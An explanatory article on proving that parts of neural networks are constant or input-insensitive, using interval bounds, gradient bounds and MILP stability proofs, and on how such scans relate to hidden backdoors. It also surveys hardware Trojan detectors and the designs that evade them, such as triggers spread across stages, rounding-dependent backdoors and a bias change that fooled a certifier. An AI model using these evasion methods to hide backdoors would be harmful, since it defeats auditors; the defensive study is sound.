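# Detecting constant and input-insensitive components in neural networks, and what this reveals about hidden backdoors

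## What it means for part of a network to be constant, and how interval bounds test for it

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and returns a score for each kind of object it can recognise. Inside the network, thousands or millions of small units each compute one number and pass it on. Some of these units give the same number for every photograph, and others ignore some of their inputs. Engineers care about such units because they can replace a constant unit with its number and get the same results from a smaller network. Security researchers care because someone who hides unwanted behaviour in a network needs a switch that stays off during ordinary use, and a part that seems never to change could contain one.

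### Neurons, layers and backdoors

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a layer of neurons by a matrix of weights, a list of biases and an activation function. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own row of weights, adds up the products and adds its bias to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies the activation function to z and passes the output to the next layer. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which outputs zero when z is negative and z otherwise. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is never positive always outputs zero and is usually called stably inactive. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is never negative always outputs z and is called stably active.

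Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute the larger of two numbers. Bollig gives the example ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which a reader can check by hand. Bollig then changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is no longer apparent what the network computes. Reading weights by eye clearly won't show what a network with millions of them will do.

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. The trigger may be a secret key or a pattern in the input, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. It may also be unrelated to the input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers that work properly on some machines and misclassify almost everything on others, depending on the precision of the machine's arithmetic or the order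 in which it adds numbers.

### Four different claims

A component is any part of a network with an identifiable output, such as a neuron, a channel, an attention head or a larger subnetwork. Here f(x) is the component's output when the network receives input x, and D is the input domain, the set of inputs that a claim about the component covers. The component is constant over D if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ in D. It is input-insensitive with respect to chosen input variables if f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most a stated tolerance whenever x and x′ in D differ only in those variables. Constancy is the special case in which every input variable is chosen and the tolerance is zero.

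Whether a component is constant depends on which inputs are allowed. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) outputs zero for all inputs between 0 and 1, because x1 + x2 never exceeds 2. If the program around the network passes in a 5 for one of these inputs, the output becomes positive. A proof about images with pixel values in [0, 1] therefore applies to the running program only if the program keeps pixel values in that range.

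Much of the research on verifying networks concerns constancy in a small neighbourhood of one input, which is a weaker claim than constancy over the whole domain. For example, with both inputs in [0, 1], the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs zero whenever each input is within 0.1 of 0.2, because x1 + x2 is then at most 0.6. But it outputs 1 at (1, 1). Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, make the same point about whole classifiers, that a proof that the label stays the same around one input gives no guarantee for any other input. Enlarging the neighbourhood to fill the domain would require the classifier to give every input the same label, which would make it practically useless, as Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) observe in *FairQuant*. A component inside a working classifier can still be constant over the whole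 domain, which raises the question of what it does there.

A component may also be constant only over a dataset. A neuron that outputs zero on every example in a test set may still be active on other inputs. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) is positive only in a small corner of the unit square, 0.5% of the area, and a test with 100 random points misses that corner about 61% of the time. For ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9.9), with ten inputs between 0 and 1, the corner is roughly 3 parts in 10^17 of the domain, so a random test would almost certainly miss it. A backdoor with an input trigger can go undetected in the same way. Its switch can stay at zero on every clean image, but it must change when the trigger is present. The switch is therefore not constant over any domain that contains the trigger, and a correct method will never prove that it is.

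All three claims leave the type of arithmetic unspecified. A component may be constant in exact real arithmetic but vary on a real machine because of rounding. A backdoor that reacts to the machine it runs on can use such a component, so the distinction matters more here than in most numerical computing.

### Interval bound propagation

Testing cannot establish that a component is constant over a domain, because the number of possible inputs is effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Bounds on the component's output can prove constancy instead. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, describe the general task as finding a lower and an upper bound for every output, given a set of inputs. If a component's two bounds are equal, the component is constant over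 that set.

The cheapest method of finding such bounds is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train image classifiers with provable resistance to small changes in the image. The method goes through the network layer by layer and carries an interval [l, u] for each neuron where an ordinary run would carry a single number. For a layer with weights W and biases b, it first rewrites the incoming intervals as a centre and a radius:

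m = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

It then computes a new centre and a new radius:

m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W|r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. With a negative weight, the largest input gives the smallest contribution, but the minus sign does not reduce the uncertainty, so the radii add up regardless of sign. The pre-activations lie between m′ − r′ and m′ + r′. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends gives valid bounds on the output. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

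Suppose x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1], so each has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. In ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), the pre-activation has centre 0.5 + 0.5 − 3 = −2 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies in [−3, −1]. ReLU maps this whole interval to zero. The output interval is therefore [0, 0], which proves that the neuron is constant over these inputs.

For ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), the centre is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1 and the radius is again 1, which gives [0, 2]. The pre-activation is never negative, so the neuron is stably active. It is not constant, because it outputs 0 at (0, 1) and 2 at (1, 0). Verification tools often treat stably active and stably inactive neurons together because both can be simplified. A tool can replace a stably inactive ReLU with 0 and a stably active one with its own input, and either replacement makes later calculations easier (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).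 A list of stable neurons may therefore include some that are not constant. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is neither stably active nor stably inactive, because its pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1].

The rule also shows how an interval of zero width can arise. The new radius is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every incoming value with a non-zero weight has radius zero. Otherwise the radius can become zero only at a ReLU, when the upper bound is zero or less. The only constant components that IBP can recognise in a ReLU network are therefore neurons that its bounds show to be stably inactive and neurons that receive only constants.

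### Cancellation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) misses constancy that comes from cancellation. Suppose a network has two identical hidden neurons, both computing ReLU(x), and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is 0 for every x. If x is in [0, 1], each hidden neuron gets the interval [0, 1]. The output interval then has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP returns [−1, 1]. Albarghouthi works through a similar network, which adds x to −x, and explains that intervals give a range for each neuron but no relation between neurons. In our example, this limitation, called the dependency problem, means the intervals allow one hidden neuron to be 1 while the other is 0, although this never happens.

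Interval bounds are exact for neurons in the first hidden layer if the inputs vary independently, because each input enters the sum once. From the second layer on, overestimation accumulates, and *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) singles out deep networks as particularly affected for that reason. If a neuron has 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1, its radius is ten times that of its inputs, and a ReLU whose interval is centred on zero only halves that radius. A few such layers make the intervals very wide.

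One remedy is to split the domain into pieces and bound each piece separately, as in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), splitting [0, 1] into k equal pieces gives the interval [−1/k, 1/k]. With 1,000 pieces, the bounds guarantee that the output stays within 0.001 of zero, which may be all a user needs. The width never reaches zero, however many pieces are used, so the method can establish insensitivity to any chosen tolerance but cannot prove exact constancy. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2^n pieces. Tighter bounds that track relations between neurons, and exact optimisation, settle many of the cases that IBP leaves open, but they require more computation.

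A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true of the model, and complete if it can prove every true property. IBP is sound but incomplete. If it returns an interval of zero width, the component is constant over the domain, but if the interval is wide, the component may vary across the whole range, only a little, or not at all.

Two inputs from the domain with different outputs are enough to refute constancy, and such a pair is often very easy to find. The tool ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), uses both intervals and concrete inputs to check security properties. It computes an interval, tries a few random inputs if the interval is inconclusive, and splits the domain if none of those inputs violates the property. It stops after a preset number of rounds. A constancy scan, meaning a pass over a network that lists every component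 with a proof of constancy, can work in the same way. It will prove some components constant, refute constancy for many, and leave the rest undecided. The undecided group may be large. Gowal and colleagues report that IBP bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks and become tight when networks are trained for tightness, which the supplier of a suspicious model has no reason to do.

### Insensitivity to some of the inputs

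One can test whether a component is constant by computing its value on any single input and comparing its values on all other inputs with that number. There is no such fixed number when testing whether a component is insensitive to some of its input variables, because its output is allowed to vary with the others. One has to compare two runs that differ only in the chosen variables. Athavale and colleagues describe statements about pairs of runs as 2-safety properties and check them by self-composition, which means analysing two copies of the network together as one larger network.

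Kim and colleagues use pairs of runs to test fairness. Their example is a small hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender of 0 or 1, and between 0 and 5 years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. Their tool, FairQuant, computes the output interval for a group of applicants once with gender 0 and once with gender 1, and certifies the group if both intervals lead to the same decision. The test is inconclusive for all 30 pairs together, but it certifies the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5. Another pair, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, gets a positive decision for one gender and a negative one for the other, which is enough to refute insensitivity to gender over the whole domain.

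Two separate interval passes work here because a decision has few possible values, but they do much worse on numerical outputs. A component that outputs x1 and ignores x2 gets [0, 1] in both passes, and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−1, 1], even though the true difference is zero when both copies share x1. This is the dependency problem, now between the two copies. The encoding in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) adds variables that track the difference between the copies at every neuron. The difference is exactly zero for any input the copies share, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. If no path leads from the chosen inputs to a component, its difference therefore stays at zero, even if its own range is wide.

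A component can also vary with the input without affecting later parts of the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test for this that also uses two copies. One copy is the full network. In the other, everything outside a chosen part is fixed at constant values. A verifier checks that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other over a region of inputs. If they do, the components outside the chosen part can be replaced by those constants without changing the output by more than that distance in that region, even if their own activations vary from one input to the next.

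Instead of comparing two runs, one can bound the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. If the rate for x2 is zero throughout a domain such as [0, 1] × [0, 1], the component's output does not depend on x2 there. If the absolute value of the rate never exceeds K, a change of d in x2 changes the output by at most K times d. In a ReLU network, one computes the rate for an input by multiplying the weights and ReLU factors along each path from that input to the output, then adding the products. A ReLU's factor is 0 if it is stably inactive, 1 if it is stably active, and the interval [0, 1] if it might switch.

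The gradient test proves that ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x2 + 1) does not depend on x2 when both inputs lie in [0, 1]. Both neurons are stably active there, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 1 − 1 = 0. IBP only bounds the output to [−1, 2], which does not show that x2 has no effect. The dependency problem can still make the gradient test inconclusive. The test succeeds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], where both slopes are 1. On [−1, 1], each slope may lie anywhere in [0, 1], so the test bounds their difference only to [−1, 1] and cannot prove that the function is constant.

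*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a network that computes zero in this way as a warning example. The paper adds that the gradient calculation at a single point is exact for almost all choices of weights. This offers little reassurance about backdoors, since a person who builds one by hand does not choose the weights at random. Rounding in software can also cause errors. In the paper's experiments, it led three existing tools to calculate the greatest rate of change of a tiny network as 0.041, when the true figure was 0.323.

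### Rounding

Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation. In the common 64-bit format, binary64, the next number after 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) that can be stored is 2^53 + 2. The default rule rounds to the nearest storable number and breaks ties by choosing the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, so 2^53 + 1, which is halfway between the two, becomes 2^53. Hence (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. The order of addition changes the answer, which cannot happen in exact arithmetic.

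A component can therefore be constant in exact arithmetic but vary in floating point, or the reverse. For x in [0, 1], the expression (x + 2^53) − 2^53 equals x in exact arithmetic, but binary64 always returns 0. Subtracting x from that expression gives 0 in exact arithmetic and −x in binary64. Gradient bounds that hold in exact arithmetic are also not guaranteed to hold in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

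Careful interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For (2^53 + 1) − 2^53, it first gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the machine's answer, 0. The widening is usually tiny, and it doesn't affect the most common kind of proof in a constancy scan, since a ReLU whose input has a clearly negative upper bound still returns exactly zero.

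However, outward rounding does not cover every machine. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval contains the machine's result if the analysis uses the same number format and adds in the same order. They also show that if the machine may add in any order, there are always sums for which an analysis in one particular order misses a possible result. For example, adding 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 from left to right involves no rounding, so the interval is [2, 2]. A machine that starts from 2^53 and adds the ones separately rounds back to 2^53 each time and ends with 0. The zero-width interval correctly proves that the exact value is 2, but it does not contain that machine's result.

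How much rounding error matters in practice seems to depend on who chose the weights. Murray applied a certifier whose proofs assume exact arithmetic to three ordinary image classifiers, then searched for images on which rounding made a certificate false. The search found none at the usual settings. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy went from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the gap between the exact outputs and the computed ones grew by about six orders of magnitude. The certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as safe, and for 24 of these the search found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently.

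## Searching chip designs for logic that is almost never used

Chip designers faced hidden backdoors several years before neural-network researchers did. A chip begins as text in a hardware description language, and the company making it often buys parts of that text from other firms. A dishonest supplier or employee can add a few lines that do nothing until a particular event occurs and then, for example, give an ordinary program full control of the machine. Engineers call such an addition a hardware Trojan. Like a backdoor in a neural network, it has a trigger, which turns on a harmful function called the payload. Between 2010 and 2014, several research groups tried to find Trojans by searching for logic that almost never affects anything, but Trojans were soon designed to evade each search method.

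Chips are simpler than neural networks in that each wire carries only 0 or 1 and each gate computes a simple function of its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A truth table, which has one row for every combination of inputs, can therefore fully describe a small block of gates, but it would be far too large for a whole chip. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* that even a modest processor has at least 2^655,872 states. Designers test a tiny fraction of them, and a random test has only a 1 in 2^n chance of triggering a Trojan that activates on one particular n-bit value.

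### Signals that never differ

A Trojan has to leave the chip's outputs unchanged during testing, or the testers would notice it. Hicks and colleagues used this fact to design a detection method called Unused Circuit Identification (UCI). UCI lists every pair of signals in which data flows from one to the other, directly or through other signals. It then runs the designers' tests and deletes a pair as soon as its two signals differ. For each remaining pair, replacing the logic between the two signals with a plain wire would not have changed any test result, so UCI flags that logic as suspicious.

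Their example is a circuit whose output should always equal a signal called Good. It has two control bits, a and b, and two intermediate signals, X and Y. X equals Good when a is 0 and Attack when a is 1, and Y depends on b in the same way. The output copies X when a is 0 and Y when a is 1. Tests with ab = 00, 01 and 10 run every line of the code, so a search for unexecuted lines finds nothing. The output equals Good in all three tests, and Attack reaches it only when ab = 11. UCI starts with eight pairs of signals, and the three tests eliminate all but one. That pair is Good and the output, and the attack logic lies between them.

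The difference between these two signals is constant over a dataset, the test suite, but not over all inputs, so a scan that required proof of constancy would have missed this Trojan. UCI catches it because it requires constancy only over the tests. This weaker requirement also causes false alarms, since tests leave some legitimate logic unused too.

Hicks and colleagues handled the false alarms with BlueChip, a system that replaces flagged logic with a wire and checks whether the removed logic would have produced a different value. If so, the processor interrupts itself and software carries out the instruction instead. They tested BlueChip on the Leon3, an open-source processor, with three Trojans. UCI began with about 3,050 pairs in each case, and after all the tests 39, 46 and 39 remained, of which 1, 8 and 1 belonged to the Trojan. The other 38 in each case were false alarms, many of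 them around the switch between ordinary programs and the operating system. BlueChip blocked all three attacks, though after one of them the processor could not resume normal work. On average, the software added 0.3% to running time and the extra hardware added 1.4%.

In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011), two of whom had helped design UCI, looked for circuits with hidden behaviour in which every pair of connected signals differs in at least one harmless test. They enumerated small circuits with two trigger bits by computer and kept those that behave normally unless both bits are 1. They found 2,317 circuits that evade UCI, which together compute 75 of the 256 possible functions with hidden behaviour for circuits of this kind. In these circuits the normal function appears only at the output, not on any internal wire, so UCI has no internal signal to match to the output.

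Sturton and colleagues then rebuilt one of the three Leon3 Trojans in this style, adding 19 lines of code and removing 7. The processor passed the official certification tests for its instruction set, but a user's program could still take control of it. UCI at first flagged two signals that record when the trigger instruction appears, because the tests never used that instruction and the signals stayed at 0. One harmless use of the instruction in the tests was enough to hide these signals from UCI, and an attacker could choose an instruction that the tests already contain.

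More testing doesn't fix UCI, because each added test can only shorten the list of suspicious pairs and may clear a Trojan that UCI would otherwise have flagged. Each test also gives the testers another chance to set off the Trojan directly, but this chance is negligible when the trigger is long. Sturton and colleagues also considered rewriting the circuit in simpler gates and searching for logic that a single gate could replace, but they found circuits that evade both.

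### Inputs with almost no influence

The VeriTrust tool (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) examines the inputs of a block instead of pairs of signals. Suppose a block should compute d1 AND d2, but a Trojan makes it compute something else when two extra inputs, t1 and t2, are both 1. The tests never reach the rows of the truth table where t1 = t2 = 1. VeriTrust allows those rows to take any value, so the block simplifies to d1 AND d2, without t1 or t2. The tool flags inputs that become redundant in this way. Rewiring the block does not help the attacker, because the truth table stays the same.

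VeriTrust found all 33 Trojans in its designers' experiments, while UCI missed four of the nine they inserted at the gate level. VeriTrust flagged fewer suspects than UCI, but the numbers were of the same order of magnitude. Its guarantee covers only Trojans with trigger inputs that the normal function does not use, and it assumes that the tests have not triggered the Trojan.

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification) uses no tests at all. Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan introduced it in 2013, and Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014), in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, describe how it works. For each wire, FANCI takes the block of logic that computes it and asks how much each input of the block matters. The answer is the input's control value:

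control value = (rows in which flipping the input changes the output) / (all rows)

A circuit can check n bits against a secret n-bit value and output 1 only if every bit matches. This is an AND gate with an inverter on each input where the secret has a 0. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other n − 1 bits already match. This is true in two of the 2^n truth-table rows, one for each value of the flipped bit, so each bit's control value is 2/2^n, or 1/2^(n−1). That is 1/2 for 2 bits, 1/128 for 8 bits, and about one in nine quintillion for 64 bits. By contrast, every input of an XOR gate has the maximum control value, 1, because flipping it always changes the output.

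The full table for 64 bits is far too large to compute, so FANCI estimates control values from a random sample of rows. In a sample of 32,768 rows, flipping one bit of the 8-bit comparison changes the output about 256 times. For the 64-bit comparison, the count will almost certainly be zero. Ordinary testing would fail here because it would miss the secret value, whereas FANCI uses the zero count as a sign of suspicious logic. However, the estimate cannot distinguish an input with tiny influence from one with none.

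FANCI summarises the control values for each wire, for instance by their mean, and flags the wire if this summary falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, it flags any such comparison of 11 bits or more, including legitimate ones such as a check for whether a 32-bit result is zero, so someone has to check the flagged wires by hand. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) reports that both FANCI and VeriTrust could flag every Trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection of examples.

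### The trial of FANCI

Published backdoors are a weak test of FANCI because nobody designed them to evade it. At the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, teams from several continents built backdoors to get past FANCI, and a team from Columbia University that included FANCI's inventors tried to find them. Each design contained exactly one backdoor. The attackers could choose or invent the rest of the design, and some submitted their designs without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days and spent roughly an hour per design on manual analysis. The organisers excluded backdoors that depend on physical conditions around the chip.

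FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. It missed most of the frequently active backdoors, such as one that the reset signal turned on. Waksman and colleagues had expected this, since FANCI ignores frequently active logic by design and ordinary testing should reveal it. They recommend using both methods, so that a backdoor has to be active rarely enough to escape testing but often enough to escape FANCI. This is sensible, but it requires testers who know what the design should do.

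The trial also exposed a weakness in how the prototype treats flip-flops, the memory elements that hold a bit until the next clock tick. The analysis usually stopped at a flip-flop without examining the logic behind it. One team placed roughly one flip-flop between each pair of complex gates in the critical parts of its design. Anyone looking at the list of gates could tell that something was wrong, but the payload was hard to find. Waksman and colleagues regarded this as a shortcoming of the prototype, not of the algorithm.

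### Spreading the trigger

Later in 2014, three of VeriTrust's designers turned this weakness into a general method, DeTrust, which defeats both FANCI and their own tool. Against FANCI, DeTrust spreads the trigger over several stages separated by flip-flops. If each block receives at most four trigger bits, an AND gate gives each bit a control value of at least 1/8, however long the whole trigger is, and such values are common in ordinary logic. The whole trigger is as rare as before, but this can't be seen in any single truth table, because every row counts equally there, including the row in which all the earlier stages report a match, which almost never occurs in operation. Against VeriTrust, DeTrust mixes the trigger with normal logic so that the normal function needs every input of every block.

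Zhang and colleagues put such a Trojan, with fewer than 200 gates, into each of five circuits of about 10,000 to 143,000 gates. At the threshold of 0.001 that FANCI's inventors had suggested, FANCI flagged none of the Trojans. Raising the threshold until FANCI caught the whole Trojan produced false-positive rates between 30.8% and 44.1%, too high to be useful in practice. Ten other Trojans, rebuilt in the same way, evaded ordinary testing, UCI and VeriTrust once all 12 test programs had run. With fewer than four test programs, UCI and VeriTrust flagged some of them, along with far more candidates that were not Trojans.

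One fix is to analyse several stages together. For a 64-bit trigger, the control value then drops back to about 1/2^63, and the Trojan stands out again. But the analyst does not know how many stages to include, the truth tables grow exponentially with each added stage, and many ordinary inputs also have very little influence across several stages. In the worst case, this amounts to checking every state of the chip. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the most sensitive parts, such as a cryptographic module, tracing which logic can affect them, and running the multi-stage analysis only on that logic. Sturton and colleagues had similarly recommended formally verifying small critical modules. Trying to prove the rule for entering the processor's privileged mode would have exposed their own backdoor.

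They had also asked future designers of detection tools to state which class of Trojans a tool covers. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*, did this for their tool, HaTCh. They define a class of Trojans that grows exponentially with the number of wires and prove that HaTCh has a negligible probability of missing a Trojan in that class. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) lists Trojans outside the class, including those without a trigger and those added during fabrication.

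More recent work still relies on rarity, usually together with other clues. For example, *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) gives high scores to low-activity control signals that enter arithmetic logic in unusual places. Other methods search for known Trojan designs. A 2025 contest covered ten types of Trojan, and *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) used hand-written searches for the structure of each type. It averaged 2.957 points out of 3 on the infected designs, beating a machine-learning baseline, but such searches have no obvious way to find a Trojan of an unfamiliar type.

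### From wires to neurons

A search for insensitive neurons has many of the same weaknesses. It examines parts one at a time, and an attacker can spread a trigger over several layers so that every neuron involved also responds to some ordinary inputs. Flagging neurons that are nearly constant, rather than only those that are exactly constant, involves the same tradeoff between missed backdoors and false alarms. Ordinary networks also contain unused parts, which is why engineers can prune neurons that stay inactive on test data. As with UCI, a larger test set shortens the list of inactive neurons and may remove the backdoor's neuron from it.

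The measures are harder to transfer, because they depend on wires with only two values. A neuron's output can change by any amount, so the analyst must choose how large a change to test and which inputs to average over. Small influence is also less suspicious in a network, since a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs will often depend only slightly on each. UCI's comparison is much less useful too, because two connected neurons will seldom produce exactly the same number unless both are zero. On the other hand, a network that passes data straight from input to output has no flip-flops, so an analysis such as interval bound propagation doesn't have to stop at them.

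The larger difference is that a processor has a written specification. BlueChip could remove suspicious logic because the processor's manual defines what every instruction should do, so software could carry out instructions correctly when the hardware no longer did. The rule for entering privileged mode is equally explicit, so a verifier can check it. An image classifier has no manual that gives the correct label for every possible image. If somebody removes a suspicious neuron and the output changes on a rare image, there may be no independent way to tell whether the network has lost a backdoor or something it had correctly learned.

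## Proving that a neuron can never switch on or off

Replacing a suspicious neuron with a constant is safe if the neuron provably has that value over the whole input domain, because no output in that domain changes. Some engineers search for such neurons just to make networks smaller, which they call lossless or exact compression. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) introduced an algorithm for this called LEO, and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) made the search much faster.

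Engineers usually shrink a network by deleting connections that seem unimportant, and often retrain it afterward to recover lost accuracy. Any remaining loss can affect some classes of image more than others. Exact compression avoids both problems, but it requires a proof that covers every possible input. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this means every image whose 784 pixels have values in [0, 1], including images that look nothing like a digit.

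### Describing a ReLU with linear constraints

A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a yes/no variable can select the piece. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output h, both papers introduce a number s for how far z lies below zero, and a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The constraints are:

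z = w·x + b = h − s

0 ≤ h ≤ H × a

0 ≤ s ≤ S × (1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and b is the bias. H and S are constant upper bounds on h and s, and interval bound propagation (IBP) can supply them. If a is 1, the third line forces s to be 0, so h equals z, which is possible only if z is not negative. If a is 0, the second line forces h to be 0, so s equals −z, which is possible only if z is not positive. In both cases h equals max(0, z), which is the output of a ReLU.

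To determine one neuron's state, the solver receives these constraints for all neurons in the earlier layers, together with the limits on the inputs. It then maximises and minimises z separately. The neuron is stably inactive if the maximum is zero or less, and stably active if the minimum is zero or more. The solver can often stop early, since any upper bound below zero proves that the neuron never switches on, and a single input with a positive z proves that it sometimes does.

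The same method works for components other than single neurons. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero, IBP gives an interval of positive width however finely one splits the domain. The exact maximum and minimum are both 0, which proves that the component is constant, unless rounding in the solver produces a wrong answer.

### Settling all the neurons together

LEO solves these problems one neuron at a time, which took about seven minutes for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The faster algorithm from 2021, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), uses the fact that stability is much easier to disprove than to prove. Two inputs are enough to disprove it if one switches the neuron on and the other leaves it off, and running a single input through the network shows which of its neurons are on and which are off.

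ISA keeps a list of neurons that no input has yet switched on and a list of neurons that no input has yet switched off. It begins by running the training images through the network, which takes a few seconds and shortens both lists. The solver then looks for a single input that contradicts as many of the remaining entries as possible. In other words, it maximises:

(neurons on the first list that are on) + (neurons on the second list that are off)

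ISA deletes the contradicted entries and repeats the search. Once the maximum is zero, no input in the domain contradicts any entry, so the neurons left on the first list are stably inactive and those left on the second are stably active. With N neurons, this takes at most N + 1 rounds, because the first input removes each neuron from one of the two lists and each later round removes at least one entry.

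In practice, Serra and colleagues start the solver only once and change the objective while it runs, so that states already observed no longer count. They also use the solver's intermediate solutions, in which the variable a may be a fraction such as 0.4. Although a real neuron is either on or off, the input values in such a solution are valid, and running the network on them often reveals new states. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ISA was 183 times faster than LEO at the median. On MNIST, the speedup grew with network size, from 77 times for two layers of 100 neurons to 193 times for two layers of 400.

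### Removing and merging neurons

Suppose a neuron always outputs 0.7, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies this by −2 and has a bias of 1. Deleting the first neuron and changing the second neuron's bias to 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 gives the same result. A stably inactive neuron always outputs zero, so deleting it requires no change to the bias.

Stably active neurons are not constant, but some of them are redundant. With x1 and x2 in [0, 1], consider two neurons in the same layer:

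h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)

h2 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 + 5)

Both neurons are always on, so h2 = 2 × h1 + 3. If a neuron in the next layer computes 4 × h1 + 3 × h2 − 1, this simplifies to 10 × h1 + 8, which doesn't need h2. At x1 = x2 = 0, for example, both versions give 18. LEO merges neurons in this way whenever the incoming weights of one stably active neuron are a weighted sum of the incoming weights of other such neurons in its layer. If every neuron in a layer is stable, LEO can fold the whole layer into the next one.

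This matters for anyone using a compression tool to search for constant components, because the tool may also delete neurons that vary with the input. That did not happen in the 2020 experiments, where many neurons were stably active but all of the compression came from stably inactive ones.

### How many neurons turned out to be stable

The number of stable neurons, those that are always on or always off, depends almost entirely on how the network was trained. Serra and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with and without an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all the weights to the quantity that training minimises and so pushes weights towards zero. A neuron's weights then become far smaller than its bias, so the bias alone decides whether the neuron is on. Without the penalty, they found no stable neurons. With a mild penalty, networks with two layers of 100 neurons had on average about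 30 stably inactive neurons and 29 stably active ones, and accuracy was 98.14%, slightly above the 98.00% without the penalty. A penalty five times as strong raised the stable share from 29% to 78% of all neurons but lowered accuracy to 97.14%.

The 2021 experiments covered wider and deeper networks, with five training runs for each setting and a limit of three hours per run. The table gives averages over the runs that finished.

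| Images | Hidden layers | L1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 100 | none | 97.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s | 0 |
| MNIST | 2 × 100 | 0.0002 | 97.9% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s | 0 |
| MNIST | 2 × 800 | 0.000075 | 98.2% | 12% | 22% | 1,300 s | 0 |
| MNIST | 5 × 100 | 0.0002 | 98.1% | 18% | 32% | 3,000 s | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 100 | none | 54.3% | 0% | 0% | 13 s | 0 |
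| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 100 | 0.00005 | 53.6% | 31% | 56% | 13 s | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 100 | 0.0001 | 53.3% | 16% | 20% | 12 s | 2 |

Engineers can't reliably find constant neurons by sorting the weights by size, because some of these neurons have large weights. Serra and colleagues found that deleting the smallest weights first would reach some of the connections that can be removed harmlessly only after removing 99% of the network.

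A constancy scan of a network trained with an L1 penalty may therefore flag a fifth or more of its neurons even when there is no backdoor. In a classifier trained without the penalty, even one provably constant neuron would be unusual and worth a closer look. Exact compression can't remove a backdoor with an input trigger, because the smaller network gives the same output as the original for every image in the domain, including images that carry the trigger.

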